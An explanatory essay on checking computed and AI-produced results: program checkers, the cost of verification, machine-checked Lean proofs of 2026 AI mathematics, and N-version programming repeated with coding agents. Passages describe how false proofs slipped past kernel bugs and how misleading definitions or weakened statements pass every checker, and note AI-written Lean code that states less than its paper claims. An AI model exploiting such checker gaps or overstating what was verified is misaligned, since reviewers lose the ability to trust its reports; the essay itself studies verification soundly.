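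One checker tests programs that decide whether two graphs are the same except for the labels on their points. Suppose a program reports that graphs G and H are different but gives no certificate. The checker tosses a coin to pick one of them, relabels its points at random, and asks the program whether the result matches G. A correct program will answer "yes" whenever the coin picked G and "no" whenever it picked H. But if G and H are in fact the same, the program can't tell which one was relabelled, so its answers will match the coin toss only half the time. After twenty rounds, the chance that the checker accepts a false report is less than one in a million.

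Blum and Kannan also required the checker's own work to grow more slowly than that of any program that solves the problem. Ergün, Kannan and colleagues (1999) point out in *Spot-Checkers* that a checker meeting such a requirement must differ from every correct program for the task. This rules out both re-execution and a second full solution by another method. A program checker therefore cannot repeat a mistake simply by being a copy of the proposer, although the two can still share a wrong specification.

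Ergün and colleagues reduced the work further by accepting a weaker guarantee. Their checkers read only part of the data and reliably catch only outputs that are far from correct. To test whether a list of a million numbers is in order, one checker picks entries at random and searches for each by repeatedly halving the list, as if it were sorted. Any two entries it can find this way must be in the right order relative to each other. Each search takes about 20 comparisons. If 1% of the entries cannot be found, 300 searches, or about 6,000 comparisons, will include at least one of them 95% of the time, but the same number of searches will probably miss a single misplaced entry.

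### When checking costs as much as producing, or more

Many tasks are no faster to check than to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei sorts tasks by how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to do. A sudoku takes many attempts to solve but moments to check, and factoring a large number is similar. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, since the checker has to read all the digits anyway. Wei says the same of some data-processing programs, because following another person's code can take as long as writing one's own. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and finding out whether a diet improves people's health takes years, although proposing the diet takes a minute.

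In the last two cases, the person who produced the answer never established that it was true. Looking up every claim would have taken the writer at least as long as it takes a careful reader to repeat the lookups. Language models have widened this gap between the effort of producing an answer and the effort of checking it. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* describes an economic model by Christian Catalini and two other researchers in which AI makes work cheap to produce but not to judge. A source for each claim acts as a partial certificate. The reader no longer has to find the source, but still has to confirm that it is reliable and supports the claim.

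Preparation can also reduce the work of checking. Wei notes that an answer key makes competition mathematics trivial to mark, and that a good set of tests does much the same for code. Writing the tests may take a day, but they can then check thousands of programs. An answer key is less useful for a new question, because making one requires solving the problem first.

### Verifier's law and an objection to it

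Wei proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He argues that training works best when people agree on what a good answer is, and when checks are fast, can run many at a time, track quality closely, and can rank answers by quality. One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side one. A program can measure any proposed packing. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes and scores solutions, does well on problems of this kind.

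Wei's main evidence for his law is that AI has solved most benchmarks, and nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to verify. But researchers choose benchmarks partly because they are easy to score, so this record contains few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. Factoring also shows that a problem can be easy to check and still be hard to solve, since nobody has published a practical way to factor the 600-digit numbers that protect much internet traffic. Checking a wrong guess doesn't show how close it was, so factoring doesn't meet Wei's condition that answers can be ranked. The law is more convincing as an account of what helps training than as a prediction about every checkable problem.

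John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disputes the belief that verifying is generally easier than producing, which underlies much of the optimism about checking. People often borrow this belief from computer science, where most experts expect that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. Wentworth objects that this expectation concerns only problems selected because their solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. This is easy to do in one line, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

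Comparing the work of writing a program that stops with the work of checking whether a program stops is uneven, because the producer can choose which program to write, while the checker must handle every possible program. A customer who only wants a program that stops can reject any submission that does not obviously stop, or require a proof that it does. The same solution works for a number that is the product of exactly two primes. A producer can make one by multiplying two 300-digit primes, but a checker who receives only the product faces a very hard factoring problem. If the producer must also supply the primes, the check becomes easy.

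Wentworth's objection is stronger for claims that something never happens. Demonstrating an attack can confirm that a program has a security hole, but no demonstration can establish that it has none, because that claim covers every possible input. Finding and repairing holes one by one doesn't establish it either. A formal proof might, but only for the properties written into the specification, and many useful programs have no such proof. Checking a result therefore takes less work than producing it when the customer can insist on a certificate and reject answers without one. When no practical certificate exists, there is no guarantee that checking will take less work.

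### When a check pays

A cheap check can still cost more than it saves, and an expensive one can be a bargain. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of wrong outputs that the check flags, and f the share of correct outputs that it flags by mistake. Running the check costs c per output, reviewing a flagged output costs h, and a wrong output that gets through costs L. If a review always finds and corrects the error, the check pays when

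e·d·(L − h) > c + (1 − e)·f·h.

The left side is the average saving from errors caught, and the right side is the cost of running the check plus the cost of false alarms.

Suppose a model fills in customs declarations and gets 2% of them wrong, at an average cost of 400 euros per error. A check costs 0.50 euros per declaration, catches 80% of the errors and flags 5% of the correct declarations. Reviewing a flagged declaration costs 10 euros, so each caught error saves 390 euros, an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 390 = 6.24 euros per declaration. The check and the reviews of correct declarations cost 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.99 euros per declaration, which leaves a net saving of 5.25 euros.

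If a better model makes errors in only 0.2% of declarations, the saving falls to 0.62 euros while the costs stay at about one euro, so the check loses money. It breaks even at an error rate of 0.32%, where false alarms account for about half the cost. But if an error cost 4,000 euros instead of 400, the check would still pay for itself at an error rate of 0.2%.

The catch rate d must be estimated from the errors this proposer makes. In the earlier example of two checkers with correlated errors, treating the errors as independent would overstate the saving by about a factor of two.

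The condition also helps decide which items to check. Suppose a full recalculation costs 5 euros, catches every error and raises no false alarms, and that 1% of items are wrong. If we ignore the small cost of corrections, recalculation is worthwhile for any item on which an error would cost more than 500 euros. A company could recalculate all of those items and a random sample of the rest.

### What spot checks find

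If each item has the same independent chance q of selection, and recalculation always exposes an error, a spot check finds at least one of k errors with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k:

| Errors in the batch | 1% of items checked | 5% checked | 20% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 67% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 99% |
| 60 | 45% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Recalculating a random 5% of items finds at least one of 20 errors about 64% of the time, whether the batch contains a thousand items or a million. If there is only one error, it is found 5% of the time, however serious the error is.

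On average, a 5% sample contains only one of the 20 errors, so a company that corrects only what it finds leaves the other 19 in place and gets little benefit. Finding an error should lead to a wider check, beginning with items that might share the same cause, such as an out-of-date exchange rate.

If 1% of all items were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time. An error-free sample of that size is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, and it gives an upper limit for e in the cost condition. This reasoning fails if the proposer can tell which items will be sampled, so the checker should draw the sample after the answers are submitted.

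Where a test like Freivalds' exists, it is far better than sampling. Suppose one entry is wrong in the product of two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns. Recomputing a random 5% of the entries takes 50 billion multiplications and finds the error 5% of the time. Twenty trials of Freivalds' test with random vectors take 6 billion multiplications and, ignoring rounding error, miss the wrong entry less than once in a million times, because each trial combines about half the entries in the product.

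## Machine-checked proofs of AI mathematics

A written mathematical proof is an incomplete certificate, because its author leaves out steps that an expert can supply. The expert may need months to supply them, or may overlook one that fails. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step is present and follows from fixed rules. In 2026, AI companies used a proof assistant called Lean to check proofs millions of lines long.

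### How Lean checks a proof

This short theorem follows an example in the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*:

```
theorem swap (r s : Prop) : r ∧ s → s ∧ r :=
  fun ⟨hr, hs⟩ => ⟨hs, hr⟩
```

The first line is the statement that, for any propositions r and s, if "r and s" is true, then so is "s and r". The second line is the proof. Lean treats a proof as an object with a type, much as 7 has the type "whole number", and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. A proof of "r and s" is a pair made of a proof of r and a proof of s. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The function in the second line takes a pair and returns it in reverse order.

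The kernel is the small part of Lean that decides whether a proof is valid. Here it does the following:

1. It takes an arbitrary pair of type r ∧ s and labels its parts hr, which has type r, and hs, which has type s.
2. The result must have type s ∧ r, so its first part must have type s. The proof supplies hs, which does.
3. The second part must have type r. The proof supplies hr, which does.
4. The whole function therefore has the type in the statement, and the kernel accepts it.

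If the author had forgotten to swap the parts, step 2 would have a proof of r where a proof of s was required, and the kernel would reject the theorem. Some steps involve calculation. For example, the kernel checks that 2 + 2 = 4 by evaluating both sides and comparing the results.

People rarely write proof objects by hand. They use commands called tactics, which search for a proof and build the object, or they ask a language model to write the code. The kernel checks only the finished object, so an accidental bug in a tactic or a model's bad guess leads to a rejection rather than a false theorem.

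A human referee gets tired, and may read a familiar-looking argument less carefully than an odd one. The kernel applies the same rules to every step, whether it is checking the swap or a million lines in a style no mathematician would choose. Extra length only adds computing time and memory. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of Lean checkers, includes a 1.5-gigabyte file of proofs about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations of fluid flow. The official kernel rechecks it in about 11 minutes of processor time.

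### Adding a second kernel

The kernel is a program and can contain bugs, so Lean can export a proof for a separately written kernel to check again. The main alternative, nanoda, is written in Rust, while the official kernel is written in C++. Both use the same exported proof and the same rules of Lean's logic, but a coding mistake in one is unlikely to appear in the other.

In July 2026, a false proof passed both Lean's official kernel and the checker nanoda. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you repeatedly halve a number when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, traces the failure to two unrelated bugs. The official kernel skipped the check on one part of a complicated data type. nanoda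 checked that part but failed to check a type name elsewhere. Kumar's proof used an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted and put it in the part that the official kernel didn't check.

Kumar had used a week-old copy of nanoda, and its developers had just fixed the bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design.

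The formula for false agreement gives an average over many claims, so it offers little reassurance when someone is searching for a false proof that both kernels accept, because they need to find only one. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who develops Lean checkers, reports that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such bugs unless someone had asked it to.

Lawrence Paulson, who helped create Isabelle, a proof assistant that rivals Lean, doubts that second kernels are worth the effort. Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel had missed. He sees the size of Lean's kernel, which contains complicated rules for data types, as the problem. Other systems start from a few simple principles and derive such rules from them, so a mistake in the derivation can't produce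 a false theorem.

Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used a cybersecurity model to find several more bugs in the official kernel, and that nanoda, the second kernel, caught all of them. This partly answers the objection, because it shows that the second kernel rejects false proofs that the first accepts. However, these proofs came from a deliberate search for bugs, and none was of a theorem that anyone believed.

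Lean's developers have since added kernels with their own proofs of correctness. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which Claude models wrote under Breitner's close supervision. Its proof shows that everything it accepts is consistent if ordinary set theory is. The official kernel checked that proof, but a bug in the compiler could still affect con-leche, so the developers also made a Rust version, con-ron, which uses a different compiler. When the mathematician Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, people used con-leche to check it.

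### The proofs of 2026

Some of the year's machine-checked proofs established new theorems, and others put long human proofs into Lean:

| Theorem | Organisation | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| The Navier–Stokes equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force (new) | OpenAI | About 10,000 agents and 88 hours, then 17 hours for the Lean version |
| The Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down with no outside force (new) | OpenAI | Nearly 100 agents and about 50 hours |
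| Local smoothing conjecture, on how sharply waves can focus (new) | OpenAI | Lean version completed the day after the proof |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (known) | Anthropic | Dozens of agents under one researcher, 11 days |
| Classification of finite simple groups (known) | Axiom Math | Dozens of agents, 24 days |

The figures for the two fluid proofs come from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The agents working on Navier–Stokes exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote the Lean version. OpenAI gave the date of the local smoothing proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) notes that the result also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. The same OpenAI release included a proof that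 quantum Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object.

Anthropic described its work on Fermat's Last Theorem in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) concerns a human proof of about 15,000 pages across many publications. The agents found mostly minor errors in the published arguments. People had relied on this proof for decades, so the errors are a fair measure of what referees miss.

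In October, the same autumn as the Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills results, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. A sign error later led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code, according to the Xena Project's blog post on interpreting such code, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

The check can be difficult to run on very large proofs. Anthropic asked the post's author to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's own computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a machine lent by Anthropic, with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, so the person checking the proof depended on Anthropic for the hardware. Another Lean project has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura warns that the present method of rechecking with outside kernels does not scale to that size.

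### Whether the formal theorem is the intended one

The kernel compares a proof with a formal statement. It has no access to what the person who wrote the statement had in mind. The Xena Project post illustrates this with a formula that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Fermat's Last Theorem could be mistranslated into Lean as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ." This statement is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

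This slip is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and the failure would lead someone to recheck the statement. A slip that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the author means to exclude zero with the condition a > 0 but types a < 0. No natural number is less than zero, so the condition never holds and the theorem is true whatever its conclusion. A model could prove it in a line or two, and every kernel would accept the proof.

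Misleading definitions can cause the same problem. If a file redefines the plus sign so that it adds one extra, "2 + 2 = 5" is true in that file. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, built seven tiny Lean files, six of them misleading, and all seven compiled. Automated checks caught three of the misleading files. The other three used misleading definitions or types and passed both the official kernel and nanoda, so only a person who read the definitions would notice the problem.

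Reading the definitions is quick for a tiny file but can be a large job for modern mathematics. Axiom Math's statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-written library. The theorem lists all of these groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the definitions describe them. The Xena Project post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which fit no general pattern, and considered the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right.

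A machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups is evidence against some errors in the library's definitions. If the library defined one sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and have no proof. But if a definition covered too many groups, the list would still be complete. The proof is no evidence against that mistake unless the theorem also states that every group on the list is simple.

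Axioms need a separate check. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and any file can add more to the few standard ones. If a file adds the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, the kernel will accept a one-line proof of it. The keyword "sorry" is a similar shortcut that fills a gap in an unfinished proof. Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, and the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* guidelines require a claimed proof to use only the standard axioms.

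A tool called Comparator automates much of this checking. The user writes the theorem in one file and the proposer supplies the proof in another. According to its description on Ecosyste.ms, the tool confirms that both files contain the same statement, that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that the kernel accepts the proof. This stops a proposer from quietly changing the theorem, but the user's own file can still state the wrong theorem.

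### What the Yang–Mills committee had to judge

OpenAI gave its Yang–Mills material to five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross. A computer had already established that the proof was valid. In a statement of 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were comparing the Lean definitions and problem statement with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and checking that the formal version matched the informal account.

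By 25 November, Douglas and colleagues had concluded that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. An existence proof shows only that some object has the listed properties, and this list was too short. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

So the mathematics was right, but the original check was inadequate. Rerunning the proof through more kernels would not have revealed this, because each would have checked the same weak statement. People who knew what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory had to spot the weakness. Even the stronger result covers only half of the Yang–Mills Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November.

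The committee also had to decide when to release the proof. It was criticized for holding the material back while it worked, and then argued that the weak theorem and the missing credit justified a short, fixed delay. But it did not think the group applying such a policy should also set it, and on 25 November it released everything it still held, marking the unchecked items as unassessed.

### A correct statement of the wrong problem

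A formal statement can match the official wording of a problem and still miss what most experts wanted to know. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium Prizes, allows four versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's main result is version C, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most researchers had been thinking of a fluid with no such force. In September three mathematicians showed that OpenAI's method could never work without a specially contrived force.

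That criticism concerned the choice of problem, not the proof. The version without a force was resolved soon after, in November, when Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge proved, with heavy use of AI, that the equations can still break down. Terence Tao described the result in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026).

### How often code and paper differ

According to the Xena Project post, 290 of the results in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code. In around 38 of them, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside a paper's title could easily assume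 that its main theorem had been checked.

The 13% rate covers only missing statements, which are comparatively easy to spot, and not theorems that look right but are slightly too weak, like the first Yang–Mills statement. For many of the papers, nobody had yet checked systematically for such theorems, though the post's author had no reason to expect failures.

A much smaller audit, Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, found mismatches of the subtler kind. It covers 26 Lean files behind claims on the site's own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, yet thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files prove. One site's audit of itself can't establish a general rate, but it shows that agreement among kernels is little evidence that the surrounding text is accurate. Google DeepMind similarly warns that people still need to verify that the formal statements in *Formal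 Papers*, its collection of AI-translated papers, are faithful to the originals, even though the kernel has checked the proofs.

### Whether the written proof is right

Even when a formal proof states the intended theorem, it may not follow the original argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a GPT-6 model a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The faulty proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean's acceptance of it did not show that the original argument was correct.

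Bastounis and colleagues found milder differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. At one point the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs m + 5, and its proof uses a different calculation. A later bound on the fluid's pressure also differs in both its form and its proof. These differences don't cast doubt on the main theorem, which Lean checked from beginning to end by a separate route. The researchers don't claim that the paper is wrong. They argue that a mathematician who wants to reuse one of its intermediate results can't rely on the Lean check for that result.

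Translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, provably harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program stops, so no method can work for every possible text. This result doesn't establish how often translation fails on ordinary papers.

### Who deserves credit

A Lean file records which earlier theorems a proof uses, but not where the idea for the proof came from. The Yang–Mills committee found that OpenAI had not properly credited the work its construction was based on. A similar complaint followed the Navier–Stokes paper. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing a way to construct a force that makes solutions to fluid equations break down. Riehl (2026), relying on memory and archived copies, reported that the first version of OpenAI's paper did not cite them and that the company added the citations in a revision on the day of release.

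Buckmaster also alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of his work with Alpöge, who is at Anthropic. OpenAI says it began work after a rumour that it later connected with the two men, and it recognises their priority on the Euler equations with an outside force. It denies that its researchers or agents saw their work before publication, but cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

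## Several programs written from one specification

Most software has no machine-checked proof, and its outputs often have no certificate. Engineers can still check such a program by writing it again. In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in the 1970s, several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to one another. The finished system runs every version on each input and takes the majority answer.

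### What the vote is meant to gain

Two versions cannot form a majority, but a difference between them can trigger a safe response. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes two such systems. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart, leaving the crew to land by backup procedures. Railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, turned red when two programs disagreed. A system that has to keep working when versions disagree needs at least three of them.

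The gain depends on how often the versions fail together. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, each of the three pairs fails together on one input in a trillion, so the vote goes wrong on about three in a trillion. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) calculate that such a system, running once a second, has about a one in 100 million chance of failing within an hour. If the failures aren't independent, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100.

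Working out the right answer to every test is slow, so some engineers also proposed running two versions of a program on a large number of inputs and treating all matching outputs as correct. Anyone who accepts an AI's answer because a second model agrees makes the same assumption.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption. They gave the specification for part of an anti-missile system to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. One condition is whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. Each run produces 241 yes/no results.

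The students worked alone. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the screening would not remove faults the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests in an earlier project. They counted a failure if any of the 241 results for an input differed. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar, and they estimated that a real system might take about twenty years to encounter a million of them.

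Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and all but four were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times.

The test for independence has four steps:

1. Use the programs' own failure rates p₁, p₂, ..., p₂₇ to calculate the chance that none of them fails on an input, which is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − p₂₇) if they fail independently.
2. Calculate P₁, the chance that exactly one fails, in the same way.
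3. Subtract both from 1 to get the chance that two or more fail together, and multiply by a million. This gives about 126 joint failures.
4. Compare that with the number observed, which was 1,255.

The difference is about 100 standard deviations, far too large for chance. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but the programs worked with limited precision, so they got borderline cases wrong. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student checked for an angle of zero but forgot about 180 degrees. One program failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, and the first failed in all 37 of those cases.

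Different backgrounds did not prevent shared failures. In their preliminary analysis, Knight and Leveson found that every common fault involved programs from both universities. They later noted that a student with more than ten years of professional programming experience shared failures with one who had none.

Voting still removed about 95% of the failures. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) reports that the average program failed on 698 of the million inputs, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on 37. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on about one, given the programs' individual failure rates.

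### The criticisms and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles criticised the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson eventually answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Critics of Knight and Leveson's experiment called the programming casual and said 200 acceptance tests were too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average. The failure rate was 27% in one of the critics' own experiments, although Knight and Leveson conceded that its inputs may have been deliberately difficult.

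Another objection concerned the definition of failure. If two of three programs fail in different ways, the vote produces no majority, which is less dangerous than a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that gives no answer when it needs to has also failed. This is fair for an aircraft in flight, but less so for an office, where a clerk can look into a disagreement. The distinction didn't matter in this experiment, since the outcome was the same when Knight and Leveson repeated the vote separately on each of the 241 results.

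The critics also thought the problem was too small, since its specification was only six pages long, compared with 64 in one of the UCLA studies. Knight and Leveson pointed out that much of the extra text specified which algorithms and variables to use, which gave the programmers less room to write different programs.

Finally, critics of the Knight–Leveson experiment said that their own experiments had produced different results. But the UCLA study counted identical faults in the code and did not test whether the programs failed independently. Many joint failures in the Knight–Leveson experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs, so counting identical faults would have missed them. A NASA-led team later ran the same kind of test as Knight and Leveson on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence. The team included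 one of the critics, John Kelly, and used a development method close to UCLA's, so sloppy methods do not convincingly explain the original result.

Knight and Leveson claimed less than their critics suggested. They limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied and did not call the method useless. They objected to trusting it for extreme reliability, such as the one failure in a billion flight hours that American regulators allowed for critical aircraft systems. Testing cannot show that a system is this reliable because it would take too long. Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With ten copies running continuously, the first failure would take about 114,000 years on average. A voting system can be that reliable only if each pair of versions fails together at least as rarely, and testing for that would take just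 as long.

### Why programs fail together when their authors never met

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed why programs written by separate teams do not fail independently. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of flight software, where landing in severe wind shear is harder to program correctly than level flight in good weather. If one program fails on an input, that input was probably a hard one, so another program is more likely to fail on it too.

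Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. The average of θ over all inputs, E[θ], is the failure rate of a typical program. Now take two programs by teams that had no contact. On any particular input x, they fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives E[θ²]. Since the variance of θ is E[θ²] − E[θ]²,

P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

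The first term is what independence predicts. The second cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and a program's probability θ of failing is 0.5 on those inputs and 0 on the rest. A typical program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.005² = 0.0025% of inputs. Instead, they both fail on 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.25%, which is 100 times as many. The correlation between their errors is Var(θ) / (E[θ](1 − E[θ])), or about 0.5, even though neither team copied from the other. By the same reasoning, two AI models with no training data in common could still be wrong on the same questions.

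Comparing two programs still has some value in this example, because the second exposes half of the first one's errors. A majority vote has none. On a hard input each program is as likely to be wrong as right, and so is the majority, however many programs take part. The following table shows how often the majority fails on hard inputs of varying difficulty, counting the lack of a correct majority as a failure:

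| One program fails | Majority of three fails | Majority of five fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |

If most programs get an input wrong, adding more programs makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong on that input. Voting can still reduce the overall failure rate if such inputs are rare, but they limit how low the rate can go. Even when no input is that hard, variation in difficulty can sharply increase the number of programs needed to reach a given failure rate. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, a typical program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. If failures were independent, five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but because some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen.

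### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams draw on the same range of methods. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to projects that deliberately use different ones, for example by assigning each team its own programming language or testing procedure. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the result. Method A now has its own difficulty function θA, and method B has θB. A program written by each fails on the same input with probability

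P(both fail) = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose 1% of inputs involve awkward geometry and another 1% involve awkward timing. Programs written by method A fail only on half of the geometry inputs, and programs written by method B fail only on half of the timing inputs. Each program fails on 0.5% of inputs, but an A program and a B program never fail together. This is better than independence, under which both would fail on 0.0025% of inputs.

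Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project. Littlewood and Miller estimated a positive correlation from the Knight–Leveson data. They found a negative one in another experiment, in which the researchers had planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues consider that case rather contrived.

Using different methods can help even when the correlation is positive. If methods A and B produce equally reliable programs, a mixed pair fails together no more often, on average, than same-method pairs do. But if B's programs are much worse than A's, two A programs may be the better choice. The guarantee also assumes that the system fails only when every version fails. Under majority voting among three versions, a mixture of methods can do worse than a single method.

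### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment forty years later in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI in place of students. They gave the same specification to 23 models running in five coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, making 69 attempts. Twelve produced no usable program, five crashed and four failed at least one of the 200 acceptance tests. They ran the other 48 programs on a million random inputs, using a new reference program to supply the right answers.

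Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Changing the language or the agent often made no difference to which inputs caused failures. In 81 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle sometimes contains them. For example, a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

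The published counts match exactly if 18 of the 48 programs shared the mistake and failed on the same 419 inputs. There are 17,296 ways to choose three of the programs, and 5,406 of these groups include at least two of the 18. In each of those groups, the faulty programs win a majority vote on all 419 inputs. Two programs picked at random would both have the mistake about one time in seven, and comparing their outputs would then usually miss it.

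Ron and colleagues conclude that voting is still worthwhile, since the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. That drop overstates the usual benefit. One program failed 10,469 times, over half of the 18,597 failures across all 48 programs, and two better programs can easily outvote it. Without it, the averages are about 173 for one program and 123 for three, a reduction of 29% instead of 66%. Voting protected well against one unusually bad program but did little about a mistake that more than a third of the programs shared.

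### Ambiguous specifications

An unclear specification can also cause shared errors. Ron and colleagues blame unclear wording for most of the failures they found, but the circle question has only one right answer, and 30 of the 48 programs avoided the mistake. A better example is a pair of conditions about the angle that three points form. The specification does not settle whether a program should measure the angle itself or the larger angle on the other side. In exact arithmetic the choice does not matter, but the programs treat nearly equal numbers as equal, so they can give different answers when an angle is very close to the limit.

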